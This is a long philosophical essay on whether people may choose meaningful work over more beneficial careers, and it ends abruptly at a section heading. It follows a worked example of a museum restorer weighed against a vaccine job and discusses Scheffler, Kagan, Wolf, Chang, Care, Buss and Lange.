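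These conditions are hard to meet together. Heyd thought that the strength of reasons to promote human welfare cannot be compared with that of reasons to pursue one's own ends. That explains why Ana may choose either job, but Kagan objects that it leaves no way to explain why anyone must help when helping requires almost no sacrifice. Nagel thought they could be compared. In his example, someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a reason to practise, though other people have little or no reason to care whether he does. Ana could say the same about restoration. But Kagan asks how she could be free to take the records job if her reason to stay outweighs her reasons to leave, since she would be acting against the stronger reason. The difficulty disappears if her reason to stay is only a permitting reason.

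Kagan thought Scheffler's argument was the most promising of the three, but he denied that it supplied a rationale. He accepted that giving up a project can be especially hard, and he thought any plausible theory of a person's good should count that hardship. The hardship might be a reason to put Ana's loss at 6 or 10 units instead of 4, but it gives her no reason to multiply the correctly measured loss by 25.

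He then asks what the liberation strategy adds. People do not usually act from an impersonal standpoint, and Scheffler concludes that a moral theory may free them from having to. Kagan sees no reason for this step, since morality does not have to permit something just because people will do it anyway. We also care disproportionately about our grudges, and hardly anyone thinks a moral theory should make room for those. And a limited permission does not really give the personal point of view its independence. If M were 25 and the vaccine programme's chances rose from 10% to 11%, Ana would have to leave the museum, however she felt about it. Kagan says Scheffler therefore needs to justify a partial freedom, when the facts Scheffler cites would fit complete freedom at least as well.

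This is a serious gap, but consequentialists have one too. In 1992 Scheffler challenged them to explain why impersonal considerations alone should decide what a person may do, when there is a plausible rationale for at least one exception. They cannot object merely that his theory has counterintuitive results, because theirs has many too. Kagan's criticism shows that Ana has no established right to the museum job, but not that she must leave it, unless we already accept a general duty to do the most good.

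Kagan suggested two ways to fill the gap, though he was not sure that either would work. The first was that people cannot be genuinely required to do something they lack the motivation to do. This would help Ana very little, because people often take dull jobs for the pay, and she could presumably bring herself to take one for the vaccine programme. The second was that commitments and close relationships are valuable, and that people need some moral independence to have them. This fits Ana better if restoration is a real commitment for her, but anyone defending it would still have to explain why she may protect her own commitments rather than a larger number of other people's.

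Kagan (1991), in *Précis of The limits of morality*, describes his 1989 book as an attack on two common-sense beliefs: that there are limits to the sacrifices morality can require, and that some acts are wrong even when they would promote the overall good. In *The Appeal to Cost* he again treats the personal point of view as the most promising basis for limits on required sacrifice. Eriksson (1991), reviewing the book, reports that Kagan tries to show that there is no good defence of the freedoms the moderate view allows. Berkey (2012), in *Against Moderate Morality*, sides with Kagan and Singer but acknowledges that most philosophers are still attracted to a moderate view.

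### Harming for one's own gain

Kagan's most damaging objection is that the multiplier, M, would seem to permit doing harm as well as allowing it. Scheffler's test depends on how much other people lose, not on whether the agent causes the loss or fails to prevent it. If M is large enough to let someone keep $10,000 that would have saved a stranger's life, it would apparently also let him kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

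In a similar case, suppose the city plans to close Ana's museum to pay for a vaccine programme, and she can stop the plan by secretly spoiling a shipment of vaccine. Other people would lose a net 100 units if she did, and she would lose 4 if she didn't. An M of 25 permits the sabotage just as it permits her to turn down the records job, and a theory that lets people spoil vaccines to keep their jobs is badly wrong.

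In his 1992 essay Scheffler first denies that the cases are alike. Kagan treats $10,000 as the same cost whether it comes from a bank account or from a murder, but a typical murderer also faces fear, shame, ruined relationships and a good chance of prison. Someone who gives up the inheritance may be better off without it, and then has no net loss to multiply. Ana too would probably lose more than 4 units by becoming a saboteur. But a person without a conscience who was sure of not being caught would then seem to have a permission that decent people lack. Scheffler answers that a lack of qualms does not prove that killing is in someone's interest. He may be right about most murderers, but this is a weak reason for forbidding murder.

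Scheffler also points out that a world in which people routinely killed for profit would be far worse than one in which they routinely failed to give. But no single killing would produce that world, and the multiplier applies to single acts. To use this point fully, he might have to apply the permission to rules instead, and he admits that he has not worked out how to weigh people's own interests against the general good when assessing rules.

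Finally, Scheffler offers a revised permission, which he calls the no-harm version. People may favour themselves only if they do not harm others in doing less than the best. They may still cause harm when that would bring about the best available outcome. He had held this view in his 1977 doctoral thesis but dropped it because he thought any reason against harming people for one's own gain would also be a reason against harming them for the greater good.

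By 1992 Scheffler no longer thought so. Rules against harming people are easier to teach and obey than rules that require us to prevent harm, and they fit our natural ideas about responsibility. These are reasons to distinguish causing harm from failing to prevent it when we decide which less-than-best acts to permit, but they do not show that it is wrong to cause harm when doing so produces the best result. Scheffler finds this argument forceful, but claims only that some reason of this kind could exist. He also refuses to adopt the no-harm version on intuition alone, since he has asked for more than intuition everywhere else.

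The revision would leave Ana free to decline the records job, if M is large enough, because she would be failing to help rather than causing harm. It would forbid her to spoil the shipment. Scheffler thinks his arguments extend to lying and theft, so the revised permission would probably not cover restoring looted antiquities for sale either. But he has dealt only with what the permission must exclude. He still has no value for M, and he has given critics no reason to multiply Ana's 4 units by 25 in the first place.

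### Shiffrin's appeal to autonomy

In *Moral Autonomy and Agent-Centered Options* (1991), Seana Shiffrin took up a different defence, based on autonomy. It starts from the value of deciding for ourselves how to live. If we must always take the most useful job open to us, that requirement may determine our occupation, where we live and how we spend most of our waking hours. According to Pummer, one group of autonomy-based views grounds moral autonomy in the value of non-moral choice.

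If Ana would be equally well off in both jobs, she sacrifices no well-being by leaving the museum, but she may still lose a say in what her life will be like. An appeal to autonomy can account for this loss, while the multiplier cannot. The loss also differs from the hardship of giving up a project, so Kagan cannot dismiss it as hardship we have already counted.

Kagan could still say that autonomy is one more good to promote. A child the vaccine saves may have sixty years of choices ahead of her, and Ana would give up only some of hers. To resist this, Ana's defender has to hold that autonomy limits what morality may require of her, rather than merely adding to the good in her life. Kagan would want a reason for that limit too.

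It is also unclear how much choice autonomy requires. If Ana had to take one of ten useful health jobs, she would have a fair amount of choice but could not take the museum job. To protect the work she wants, an argument from autonomy must show that she needs more options than these, or explain why this particular choice is so important to her control over her life. The argument also does not show by itself how many vaccinations are worth giving up for the sake of autonomy.

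### Good enough outcomes and good rules

Some consequentialists try to limit the demand without giving anyone's interests extra weight. Satisficing consequentialists, including Michael Slote, a leading figure in the 1980s, hold that an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough, even if a better one is available. Ana's museum job produces 24 units a year, including the 4 units of her own well-being that she keeps, while the records job produces 120. She may stay if 20 units is good enough, but if an outcome has to be at least half as good as the best available, she needs a job that produces at least 60.

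The threshold is as hard to fix as M was, and simple satisficing leaves out why Ana wants to stay. She would have the same permission if she enjoyed records management just as much as restoration. If saving one drowning child were good enough, a rescuer could leave a second child in the water even though saving both would be no harder. And if the threshold were 60 units, Ana would have to take a job that met it even if every such job made her miserable. Someone who thinks the meaning of her work matters to the choice should look for a theory that includes what she would lose.

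Rule consequentialists judge acts by the set of rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted it. Scheffler left this theory out of his 1982 book, though his later suggestion about applying the permission to rules resembles it. A rule that everyone must take the job with the greatest expected impact would be very hard to teach and follow. It might also lead hundreds of people to apply for each post at the vaccine programme and leave the museums without staff. A better rule might require people with money or time to spare to give a moderate share of it to those who are badly off, and otherwise let them choose their work. Ana could then stay at the museum as long as she gave her share.

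Most people do not follow this rule, so the rule is open to Singer's objection to giving only £5. Rule consequentialists can add a rule that we must prevent disasters even when others do nothing, but they then have to say how bad a disaster must be and how much a person must give up to prevent it. Under a moderate version, Ana could probably turn down a 10% chance of doing 1,200 units of good a year, but she might have to leave the museum if she were the only person who could stop an epidemic.

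## Meaning as a reason of its own, 1982 to 2026

Scheffler's permission applies whether or not a project is worth having, but most people who say they want meaningful work think they are asking for something more important than a pleasant job. The philosopher Susan Wolf has tried to explain why it is more important, starting with a description of a life that has no room for it.

### Moral saints

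In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) defined a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and said she was glad not to be one. She described a Loving Saint, who finds his happiness in other people's happiness, and a Rational Saint, who wants what most of us want but gives it up out of duty. Both spend their lives helping others, which leaves no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. Nobody needs any particular one of these to live well, but Wolf thinks a life with nothing of the kind may seem "strangely barren".

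An aspiring concert pianist gives up a lot too, but only because her love of the piano is stronger than her other desires. Wolf thinks the desire to be as good as possible is different, because a saint ranks it above all his other desires and keeps those only while they serve it. He may play golf if a good game will secure a donation to Oxfam, but he can't take it up for its own sake. He can't justify elaborate cooking either, because the labour that goes into a duck pâté could always do more good elsewhere. Wolf says that if we can justify such cooking at all, it is because we have decided not to test every activity against morally better alternatives. Ana's restoration work would also fail that test.

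Wolf objects to sainthood as an ideal because some of the qualities a saint lacks are good ones, which we ought to admire. She says our reluctance to give up things we enjoy might excuse us for not being saints, but it is no objection to the ideal. So Ana can say that skilled restoration is an excellent thing to devote a life to, as well as something she likes.

Adams (1984) replied in *Saints* that real saints have rarely been dull and know joys nobody else does. This is a good objection to Wolf's portrait, but it supports taking the records job only if Ana could do that job wholeheartedly.

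In *Moral Saints*, Wolf asks which lives make good ideals, not how much we owe other people, so the paper doesn't show that Ana may stay at the museum. Wolf says that common-sense morality does not require sainthood, and that failing to be a saint is not in itself immoral. But that doesn't make every way of falling short permissible, since someone who walks past Singer's drowning child also falls short of sainthood.

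Taking the records job wouldn't make Ana a saint, either, since she could manage vaccine records until five and play the oboe in the evening. To use Wolf's argument against a duty to take the job, she would have to show that the same duty would also require her to give up her evenings. Singer's strong principle might well require that, but a more limited duty to choose a useful career would not.

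Wolf also concedes that the happiness a well-rounded life brings to a person and her neighbours is "pathetically small" compared with what she could do for the sick and the starving. She also refuses to set an upper limit on moral goodness. She thinks Jane Austen is as reasonable a role model as Mother Teresa, but that it is absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was morally better. She concludes that moral ideals need not make the best personal ideals, because morality should not be our only guide to how to live. Ana might therefore live just as well at the museum, even though she would be a morally better person in the records office.

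Two years before Railton described his sophisticated consequentialist, Wolf considered a utilitarian who keeps up a few interests but is ready to drop any that stop serving the general good. She thought a passion held on that condition could only be weak and rather peculiar. The utilitarian would value roses as a contribution to human happiness, while another gardener might love them for their beauty and refuse to swap them for something that made people happier.

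### Loving what is worth loving

Wolf (2010), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, thinks a life gets meaning from loving things that are worth loving and engaging with them in some positive way. The second gardener does both. For Wolf, admiring roses from a distance isn't enough, and neither is growing them without caring about them.

Her own example is writing a philosophy article. She struggles over it because she wants the argument to be sound and the prose clear. Beyond a certain point she neither knows nor cares whether the extra work is good for her, so self-interest doesn't explain why she goes on. Morality doesn't explain it either, because nobody has a right to a better article from her, and if she cared only about the good of the world she could probably find something more useful to do. She acts for the sake of the article, and she calls such reasons "reasons of love".

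Wolf explained, in reply to the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun, that reasons of love are reasons to do something, such as help a friend move house, and not reasons to love the friend in the first place. She added that meaning tends to come from acting on such reasons, which need not involve wanting a meaningful life. This affects who can appeal to them. A restorer of twenty years who stays late because a glaze is flaking has a reason of love, but a graduate who wants a meaningful job and doesn't yet love any particular kind of work can only hope to have such reasons later.

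Wolf concludes that it need not be irrational to spend our time on something that is neither best for us nor morally best. Her claim is about what it makes sense to do, not what morality permits, so someone who thinks that moral duties always come first could accept everything she says about love and still hold that Ana must leave the museum. Wolf also doesn't say how much other people may lose when we act on a reason of love, so her account gives no value for the multiplier M.

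### The museum and the bus timetables

Ana's museum work easily passes Wolf's test. She loves it, she does it well, and old objects are worth preserving. Their worth may even go beyond the 20 units of good the job does for other people.

In *Good-for-nothings*, Wolf (2010) discusses the seventeenth-century Dutch painter Gerrit Dou. Holland then had so many good painters that perhaps nobody would have been worse off if Dou had become a chemist, because people would have enjoyed other pictures just as much. Yet his paintings are excellent, and it would still have been a great shame if he had never made them. Wolf thinks their value lies in their quality and does not depend on how much they benefit us.

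The 20 units include only the benefits that people would lose if Ana left. If Wolf is right, the figure omits part of what makes restoration worthwhile, since a jug may deserve repair even if visitors would have been just as happy with the one beside it. Ana can count this value without counting the visitors' pleasure twice. But Wolf has no theory of how to weigh it against human welfare, and few people would leave a child in a burning museum to save a jug. She also says that a medical student who wants to make the world better has reason to avoid dermatology, where plenty of able doctors would gladly take her place, and consider less popular fields.

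Suppose Tom's employer pays him to copy out old bus timetables by hand, for no purpose. He loves this as much as Ana loves restoration, and he too would lose 4 units by moving to the records office. On Wolf's account his work isn't meaningful, however happy it makes him, because loving something gives life meaning only if the thing deserves it (Hauskeller 2016, *Susan Wolf on Meaning in Life*). Tom can still object that he would lose well-being, but not that he would give up meaningful work. If Ana grew tired of old jugs, she couldn't make the second objection either, because she would no longer love the work, even though it would still be worth doing.

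Calhoun would be more generous to Tom. *Doing Valuable Time by Cheshire Calhoun*, in Philosophy Now, reports her view that people live meaningfully when they spend their time on ends that, in their own best judgement, they have reason to value. She argues that if meaning required true beliefs about what matters, we might find that hardly anyone's life is meaningful. Wolf does not think we can settle what is worth loving from a completely neutral standpoint, but she doesn't leave it to each person's opinion either.

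Ana wants to justify a loss to other people, and they could reasonably ask for more than her sincere belief that jugs matter. Wolf's stricter test therefore suits her purpose better than Calhoun's view, though Calhoun may be right about what it takes for a person to make sense of her own life. Wolf's test will be hard to apply to work whose worth is less obvious than a museum's.

### Reasons that come from commitment

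Wolf's account doesn't explain why Ana should restore jugs rather than do something else just as worthy. Ruth Chang, a philosopher who writes about hard choices, thinks we can create reasons by committing ourselves. Mortimer builds a theory of meaningful work on her idea in *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, a paper from the early 2020s.

Chang distinguishes two kinds of reason. Given reasons come from facts that don't depend on our will, such as that a job pays well or saves lives. Voluntarist reasons exist because we put our will behind something, as people do when they commit to a spouse or a cause. On her view, someone who commits herself to the intellectual excitement of a career in philosophy gains a new reason to pursue it.

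Mortimer's example is a worker choosing between a disability rights group and a charity that provides mosquito nets. Both jobs are interesting, she cares about both causes, and neither job is morally better than the other. She commits to disability rights and takes that job. Mortimer thinks the commitment makes her choice of job rational and also makes the job meaningful in a way the other is not.

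The commitment can settle her choice only because the two jobs are on a par. Chang uses this phrase for options that are each better in some respects, when neither is better overall and they are not equally good. One sign of this is that a small improvement to either option leaves the choice open. If teaching and nursing are on a par for someone, an extra £10 a year for nurses won't make nursing the better choice.

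On Chang's view, Ana could not escape a duty to help by making a commitment, because a commitment can't overturn given reasons. If those reasons favour the records job, she ought to leave the museum, even though her devotion to restoration still makes her work there meaningful. Mortimer accepts this consequence and says that people sometimes should not choose meaningful work. The restriction is sensible, because without it a man could justify walking past the drowning child by committing himself to keeping his clothes dry.

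Ana might say that her two jobs are on a par once we take her own life into account as well as the good she could do. But she would need an argument for giving her own life that much weight, and the commitment can't supply it. She would also have to say when the jobs stop being on a par. If she thought her commitment could settle the choice even when the vaccine programme was certain to succeed, she would be treating the size of the benefit as irrelevant. (Pummer departs from Chang by basing the freedom to choose on autonomy, which does not require any commitment.)

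Mortimer says that nobody has to abandon their own projects to promote goods such as ending world hunger, though everyone has some obligation to promote them. Singer would reject that limit, but if Mortimer is right, Ana may be free to stay. However, Mortimer's case for the limit draws on Thomas Nagel's distinction between personal and impersonal values, not on commitment.

We can also withdraw commitments. Mortimer describes someone who commits to quitting smoking and then learns that he is already dying of something else. He may blamelessly drop the commitment, provided his smoke harms nobody else. If Ana can release herself in the same way, a critic can ask why she shouldn't do so when thousands of units of good are at stake over her career. She could not simply release herself from a promise to the museum.

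A long commitment can still strengthen Ana's case by changing the given reasons. Suppose that after twenty years her skill has raised the good her museum work does for others from 20 units a year to 30, and that she would now lose 10 units a year by leaving instead of 4. The records job would then do 90 more units of good a year for others than the museum job, so she would need an M of 9 to stay, down from 25. The required M falls only because her years of work have changed what she and other people would lose if she left.

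### Whether the more useful job is the more meaningful one

If meaningful work has to be worth doing, a critic can argue that the records job is more meaningful than mending jugs, because keeping people alive is more worthwhile. Ana's wish for meaningful work would then be a reason to take the records job.

The argument leaves out love, which Wolf's account requires as well as worth. Ana agrees that the vaccine programme is worthwhile, but she feels nothing for the work she would do there. The argument also assumes that more worth always brings more meaning. Wolf requires only that the thing be worthy of love, and a parent's life is no less meaningful because the child they love is ordinary and not a future Nobel laureate. If meaning did rise with usefulness, the most useful job would be the most meaningful one for anyone able to do it, whatever they cared about.

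However, Ana can't object that the good done by the records job would not be hers. Mortimer points out that people who want meaningful work usually want to achieve something themselves, as Newton and Leibniz each cared about being the one who discovered calculus. The records job would give Ana such an achievement, because the extra 100 units would be lost without her.

The critic's argument seems plausible partly because "meaningful" can describe how work feels or what it achieves. Mortimer separates these by imagining a worker who does mindless, purposeless work but takes a pill that makes it feel deeply meaningful. Someone looking for meaningful work could reasonably turn this job down, even knowing how it would feel, because she wants work that deserves the feeling.

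In another of his examples, Anne works for a charity that sends food and medicine to a poor country. Auditors discover that another group has been taking the supplies to a neighbouring country, where people need them at least as much. Anne's work did as much good as she had thought. If she wanted to help poor people anywhere, she may still find it meaningful. But if she cared about the first country in particular, perhaps because she has family there, she may decide that her work was never meaningful. The size of the benefit can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both versions.

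The records job is worth doing but feels empty, which is the opposite of the problem with the drudgery. If Ana took the pill the vaccine programme offered, she would care about worthwhile work and do it well. Her work would then seem to be meaningful on Wolf's account, unless love that comes from a pill is not really love. On Mortimer's account, the job would still lack the meaning that comes from commitment until Ana committed herself to it.

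No such pill exists, but people often come to care about work after they start it. Mortimer notes that joining a profession and spending time with its members can make the work seem more meaningful. He doesn't think this gives someone who considers the work worthless a reason to join. But Ana already believes vaccination is worthwhile, so a good chance of growing to love the records job would count in its favour. We have assumed so far she would always find it empty, but someone choosing a real job can't know that in advance.

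### Samuel and Bregman

The historian Rutger Bregman thinks this change of heart is common. In Vox's *Does your job feel meaningless?* (2025), an interview about his book *Moral Ambition*, he told the journalist Sigal Samuel that "follow your passion" is probably the worst career advice. He said people should find out which problems are most pressing and ask how they can help, and they will then find that they can become very passionate about the work. His example was Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, who would have stayed at home as a gardener if he had followed his passion, until the orcs came and murdered everyone he loved.

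Frodo's case is much easier than Ana's, because his own home and friends are in danger too. The story is also no evidence that people usually come to love useful work.

In the conversation that Vox published, Samuel, who used to write novels, said she would have been happy if a book of hers had deeply moved a single reader, and asked whether Bregman thought she shouldn't be. He answered that there is a place for art for its own sake, but that it is better to help many people than a few. She then read him Wolf's passage about the oboe and asked how he reconciled it with his call for moral ambition. He replied that huge numbers of people have jobs they consider socially meaningless and spend the rest of their time on TikTok, so there is little danger of his readers becoming saints.

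He is probably right about his readers, but Wolf objects to the ideal itself, however few people are likely to live up to it. His reply doesn't apply to Ana either, because she would be giving up skilled work she loves. The only people Bregman thought had gone too far were effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. He asks people to do a lot of good rather than the most they can. This leaves more room for the oboe, but like the satisficing consequentialists, he would have to say how much good is enough before he could tell Ana whether 20 units a year will do.

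Samuel returned to the subject that December in her Vox advice column, *How do you know if you're wasting your life?* (2025). A reader who had spent ten years in communications thought the work was useful but felt it achieved little compared with the careers of friends who save lives or shape federal policy. The reader asked whether it was all right to do an average amount of good and live a "small(ish) life".

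Samuel, drawing on the anthropologist Ernest Becker, suggested that much of the longing for an extraordinary career comes from the fear of death. That might ease the reader's sense of failure, but it doesn't bear on whether to change jobs, because a child saved by the friends' work benefits just as much if they did it out of fear of death. Samuel also cited Saint Thérèse of Lisieux to suggest that the world would be monotonous if everyone concentrated on the highest-impact ways of doing good. It probably would be, but one person leaving communications for global health would not make it so, just as Singer's reader could not assume that everyone else would give £5.

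She advised starting with gratitude for the good things in life, because she thinks gratitude naturally makes people want to share them. Someone who followed this advice could feel more at ease about staying in communications, but she might equally decide, out of gratitude for her good health, to work on vaccines instead.

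## Care and Buss against putting one's own career first, 1984 to 2024

Norman Care, one of the few philosophers to write directly about choosing a career, thought roughly that people must give up meaningful work even though it matters enormously to them. His 1984 article *Career Choice* argues against choosing a non-altruistic career, and he developed his position in *On Sharing Fate* (1987) and *Decent People* (2000).

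### Service before self-realisation

Care thinks we have a responsibility for our own lives and another for other people's, and that the hard question is which to put first in a major decision such as choosing a career. Kovac (2007), in *Moral Rules, Moral Ideals, and Use-Inspired Research*, sets out Care's answer and applies it to scientists. Care thinks that, in the world as it is, "competent individuals" must put service to others ahead of self-realisation, even at a heavy sacrifice. He means people who are in a position both to fulfil themselves and to contribute to other people's lives. Ana is one of them because she has two offers, but a worker who has to take whatever job he can get may not be.

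Care begins his argument by noting that we usually judge a need by its purpose. If Ana needs a fine brush to mend a jug, her need is legitimate because mending jugs is legitimate. Care adds that some purposes matter much more than others. When people need food, shelter or medical care to lead decent and productive lives, he thinks the rest of us must meet that need whatever the sacrifice. He then points out that, as everyone knows, much of the world's population lives in severe deprivation, the gap in living standards between rich and poor countries is staggering, and governments and charities are not doing nearly enough about it.

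Care calls his position shared-fate individualism, because he sees everyone, including people not yet born, as part of one closely connected moral community. He contrasts it with separate-fate individualism, which holds that the moral ties between people are weak, and with liberal individualism, a compromise that puts self-realisation first in some circumstances and service first in others. He thinks separate-fate individualism would be justified if everybody were in a position to pursue projects of their own, and liberal individualism would be appropriate if some people were not but institutions relieved their deprivation effectively. On this view, Ana must take the records job only because institutions are failing so badly, and she could go back to the museum if they improved enough.

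Care and Singer agree about Ana's two offers, but they might disagree about closer cases. Singer compares what she would sacrifice with what she would prevent, whereas Care ranks one kind of responsibility above another. Suppose a water charity offers her a job that would do 21 units of good a year, but she would also find it empty. She would give up 24 units to provide 21, so Singer would let her stay at the museum. If service always comes first, she may have to take the charity job, especially as museum visitors don't need her work in the way that people need clean water. A rule that makes her give up more than she provides is hard to defend. Care would do better to say that service comes first only when it does considerably more good.

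Kovac finds Care's arguments strong but admits that they don't completely justify so demanding a view. Care appealed to John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for society if they didn't know their own abilities or position in it. Someone who didn't know whether she would be Ana or a child waiting for a vaccine might well choose a rule that sent Ana to the vaccine programme. But she might prefer to tax everyone enough to pay a willing records manager very well, which would help the child just as much and leave Ana at her bench. Rawls's test therefore supports a shared duty to organise relief more clearly than a duty on Ana to change jobs.

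Kovac, a chemist, drew on the physicist Freeman Dyson's complaint that science does harm when it provides toys for the rich and good when it provides necessities for the poor. He agreed with Care that shared-fate individualism is the only justifiable position today, but he proposed it to scientists as an ideal rather than a rule. By the definition he borrowed from the philosopher Michael Davis, people who fall short of a moral ideal do nothing wrong. Taking the records job would then be supererogatory, and Ana could decline it.

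However, his reasons for the milder version wouldn't help her much. He says that scientists who neglect their own careers may lose the funding they need to do anything useful, that research aimed at rich customers sometimes helps the poor, and that many scientists lack the training for the most pressing problems. These reasons all suggest that the more fulfilling research may do more good than it seems to, but Ana's figures already include such effects.

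### A career as part of oneself

Care reached his conclusion while recognizing how much a career can mean to someone. He wrote that a person's hopes, energy and sense of worth may be wrapped up in the goals and standards of her work, and that "one may be, in important part, one's career". Cholbi later used this passage to defend the freedom to choose.

Care can accept this and still put service first, because he holds that morality can require a heavy sacrifice, and the passage explains why this one is heavy. It also explains why he couldn't leave careers out of the duty to help. If work takes up most of a person's energy and shapes what she hopes for, a duty that applied only to her evenings and spare money would exclude most of her life.

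However, the passage makes the records job look worse for Ana. If she became absorbed in vaccination, she would exchange one working identity for another, but if the job kept feeling empty to her, she would lose her identity as a restorer and gain no new one. Care can still say that a child's need for medical care matters more, but he is asking her to give up part of who she is, and 4 units may be too low a figure for that loss.

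### Buss's question

Sarah Buss (2006), in *Needs (Someone Else's), Projects (My Own), and Reasons*, asked whether she could justify pursuing a minimally helpful career instead of a maximally helpful one. Like Kagan, she wanted a reason to think such a choice is permissible, beyond the fact that most people believe it is.

People often answer a question like hers by arguing that their work is more helpful than it looks. In *Philosophers*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a newly tenured philosopher worried that their research produced only "egocentric pleasure". Someone replied that a city preparing for war might be foolish to scold one blacksmith for working on new alloys while the others forged weapons, since a new alloy could greatly improve the weapons. Another compared philosophers to the masons who worked on medieval cathedrals they never saw finished. David Velleman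 recommended Buss's paper, which he thought was excellent, though he disagreed with it.

The blacksmith's defence is about expected impact. If a new alloy is likely enough to save the city, his job may be the most helpful one open to him, and he doesn't need to justify doing less good. Buss's question applies to someone who accepts, as one commenter did, that philosophers are useful but would be far more useful doing other things.

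Buss's paper convinced Lange. He thought she had refuted both the arguments that the choice needs no justification and the arguments that try to provide one, leaving what he called an impasse, in which we can't justify pursuing our own minimally helpful projects. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, cites Buss, Care and Peter Unger for arguments that it is wrong to choose a non-altruistic career. He adds that Karl Marx argued for a duty to choose an altruistic one in one of his first essays. Carbonell (2013), in *What We Know and What We Owe*, reads Buss more cautiously, as raising doubts about whether the permission is real, or at least about whether it has a "deep justification".

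Carbonell also points out that Buss was questioning a strong form of the permission. Many people would agree that nobody has to take the most helpful job available. Buss doubted the stronger claim that a person in a minimally helpful job may refuse to move even to a more helpful one. The weaker claim would have let Ana choose the clinic's repair job over the vaccine programme, but she would have needed the stronger one to turn down the clinic as well.

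Buss's later work supports the cautious reading. In *Why Me?* (2024), she accepts that we are often morally permitted to put our own interests first, but she thinks we cannot offer a compelling justification for doing so.

### Searching for a justification

Buss takes an example from *Quo Vadis, Aida?*, a film about the 1995 Srebrenica massacre. Aida, an interpreter for the United Nations troops, begs the officers to let her husband and sons into their compound while thousands of people remain outside, and then to hide her family or give them false papers. Buss thinks Aida does nothing impermissible. But Buss also thinks that in Aida's place she would feel ashamed to meet the eyes of the people whose pleas she was ignoring, and that this shame would be appropriate. She then considers several ways of explaining the shame away.

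One objection is that nobody should have to justify loving her own family. Bernard Williams said that a man who rescues his wife instead of a stranger because he sees that morality permits it has had "one thought too many", and Susan Wolf agrees. Ana could say the same about her jugs. Buss replies that she is asking how much the things we love should count when we decide how to organise our lives, not asking anyone to justify loving one thing rather than another. A restorer can repair a jug without thinking about strangers, but when she commits forty years to the museum, she assumes that this is a reasonable way to spend them, and it makes sense to ask why she thinks so.

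Another defence is that everyone may favour their own interests, so Ana doesn't claim to be more important than anyone else when she favours hers. Buss objects that Ana still assumes she is justified in giving vastly more weight to her own interests, and that letting others assume the same doesn't justify this. The equal permission also helps a child without a vaccine much less than it helps a woman with two job offers.

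People may also say that they can't care about strangers as they care about themselves. Buss agrees that there are limits, but says we have little idea where they lie, because laws and institutions change how much people identify with one another. Even so, being unable to care wouldn't justify not caring, just as we don't say that a stone is justified in lacking fellow feeling.

Buss's discussion of love and agency helps Ana more. A mother who could act, and who went to great lengths for other things she valued, but never favoured her son's needs over anyone else's, would hardly love him. More generally, nobody can have goals without giving them some priority, and Buss says that even a perfectly benevolent God would have to put Her own ends ahead of other agents'. So restoration couldn't be Ana's project if she treated it as just one project among billions. But this shows only that she must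 give it some priority, not that she may give her own well-being the twenty-five-fold weight she needs to justify keeping the museum job.

The remaining defence is about what other people can reasonably demand. On T. M. Scanlon's contractualist view, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. Ana could perhaps reasonably reject a principle that required her to devote her working life to strangers. Thomas Nagel, whom Buss discusses, recognised that a comfortable person can reasonably reject a principle that would take away most of the substance of his life, but that destitute people may also reasonably reject one that leaves them destitute, so perhaps no principle would satisfy both.

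Buss accepts for the sake of argument that nobody can demand more of us than this kind of mutual respect. But she says such respect takes our self-concern for granted and requires us to accommodate one another's, so it can't show that we are right to be so concerned with ourselves. She thinks most of us also hold an ideal of solidarity. She pictures two groups of people in the same trouble. In one, people share their blankets and food. In the other, each person does everything permissible to get the best blanket and the driest ground. People in the second group can do this without violating anyone's rights, but they fall short of the ideal. Buss thinks many privileged people also fall short of it in how they spend their time and money.

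Buss's view is unusual because she holds that a permissible choice can still need justifying. On the standard account, someone who acts permissibly needs no further justification. Buss would let Ana take the museum job without wronging anybody, but would still say that Ana has no good answer when she asks herself why her craft should count for so much. Ana can't cite Buss as proof that she is free to stay, though, since Buss assumes the permission and does not argue for it.

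### Lange's reply

Lange tried to give Ana that answer by drawing on *Rescuing Conservatism*, an essay by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen objected to theories on which things matter only because of the value they carry, so that we should exchange any of them for something with more. He thought we could also value a thing as the particular thing it is, which he called particular value. We value the *Mona Lisa* for its beauty, but we also value that very painting, and wouldn't destroy it to make room for a slightly better one.

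Cohen also described personal value, which depends on someone's relationship with a thing. For example, Bob has had the same fountain pen for fifteen years. He could easily buy one with a better nib, but it would lack the personal value of his old pen. Museums already treat objects roughly as Cohen recommends. When Ana spends a month working on a cracked jug, nobody suggests that she buy a finer one to save time.

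Lange argues that careers can have both kinds of value. We understand ourselves as particular people with particular aims, and we grow more attached to those aims as we put time and feeling into them. An aspiring philosopher usually became one over years of work, hope and disappointment. If she gave up philosophy merely because another career had greater value, she would fail to recognise what her own career had gained from that history. Lange calls this position career conservatism.

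He also draws on Scheffler, who argued in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons* that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly consists in treating the other person's needs as reasons to act. Scheffler likewise said that a person who values her projects for their own sake sees them as giving her reasons that other people's projects don't. Lange wants the stronger conclusion that she really has these reasons. Cohen's two kinds of value are meant to support that conclusion.

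They do explain why a project is hard to replace, but Bob's case leaves out the effects on other people that make Ana's difficult. If Bob keeps his old pen, he merely writes with a worse nib. If he could sell it to a collector for enough to buy a sick child's medicine, having carried it for fifteen years would hardly justify keeping it. Lange writes as though Ana were simply choosing between a more valuable project and a less valuable one, but most of the vaccine project's value lies in what happens to other people.

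The people the vaccine might save are also particular individuals with histories. Someone who accepts Cohen's reasons for preserving what already exists should want to preserve them too, along with their friendships and half-finished projects. Lange needs to explain why the particular value of Ana's career should count for more than the particular value of their lives, which is close to the question Buss started with.

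He admits that he can't say how large the extra value is, only that it doesn't seem trivially small. On an impartial count, the extra particular and personal value of Ana's career would have to be 96 units a year just to make the two jobs equal. If she may give her own losses extra weight, a much smaller figure would be enough, but then the justification rests mostly on the permission to favour oneself, which still needs a defence.

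A reader of the essay made a different objection. Becoming a good moral agent may be a project too, and Lange doesn't say why only becoming a philosopher should have this special value. If Ana had volunteered at clinics since she was fifteen, helping people would be an older project of hers than restoring jugs, and career conservatism would give her reasons to do either.

### Ana at 22 and at 45

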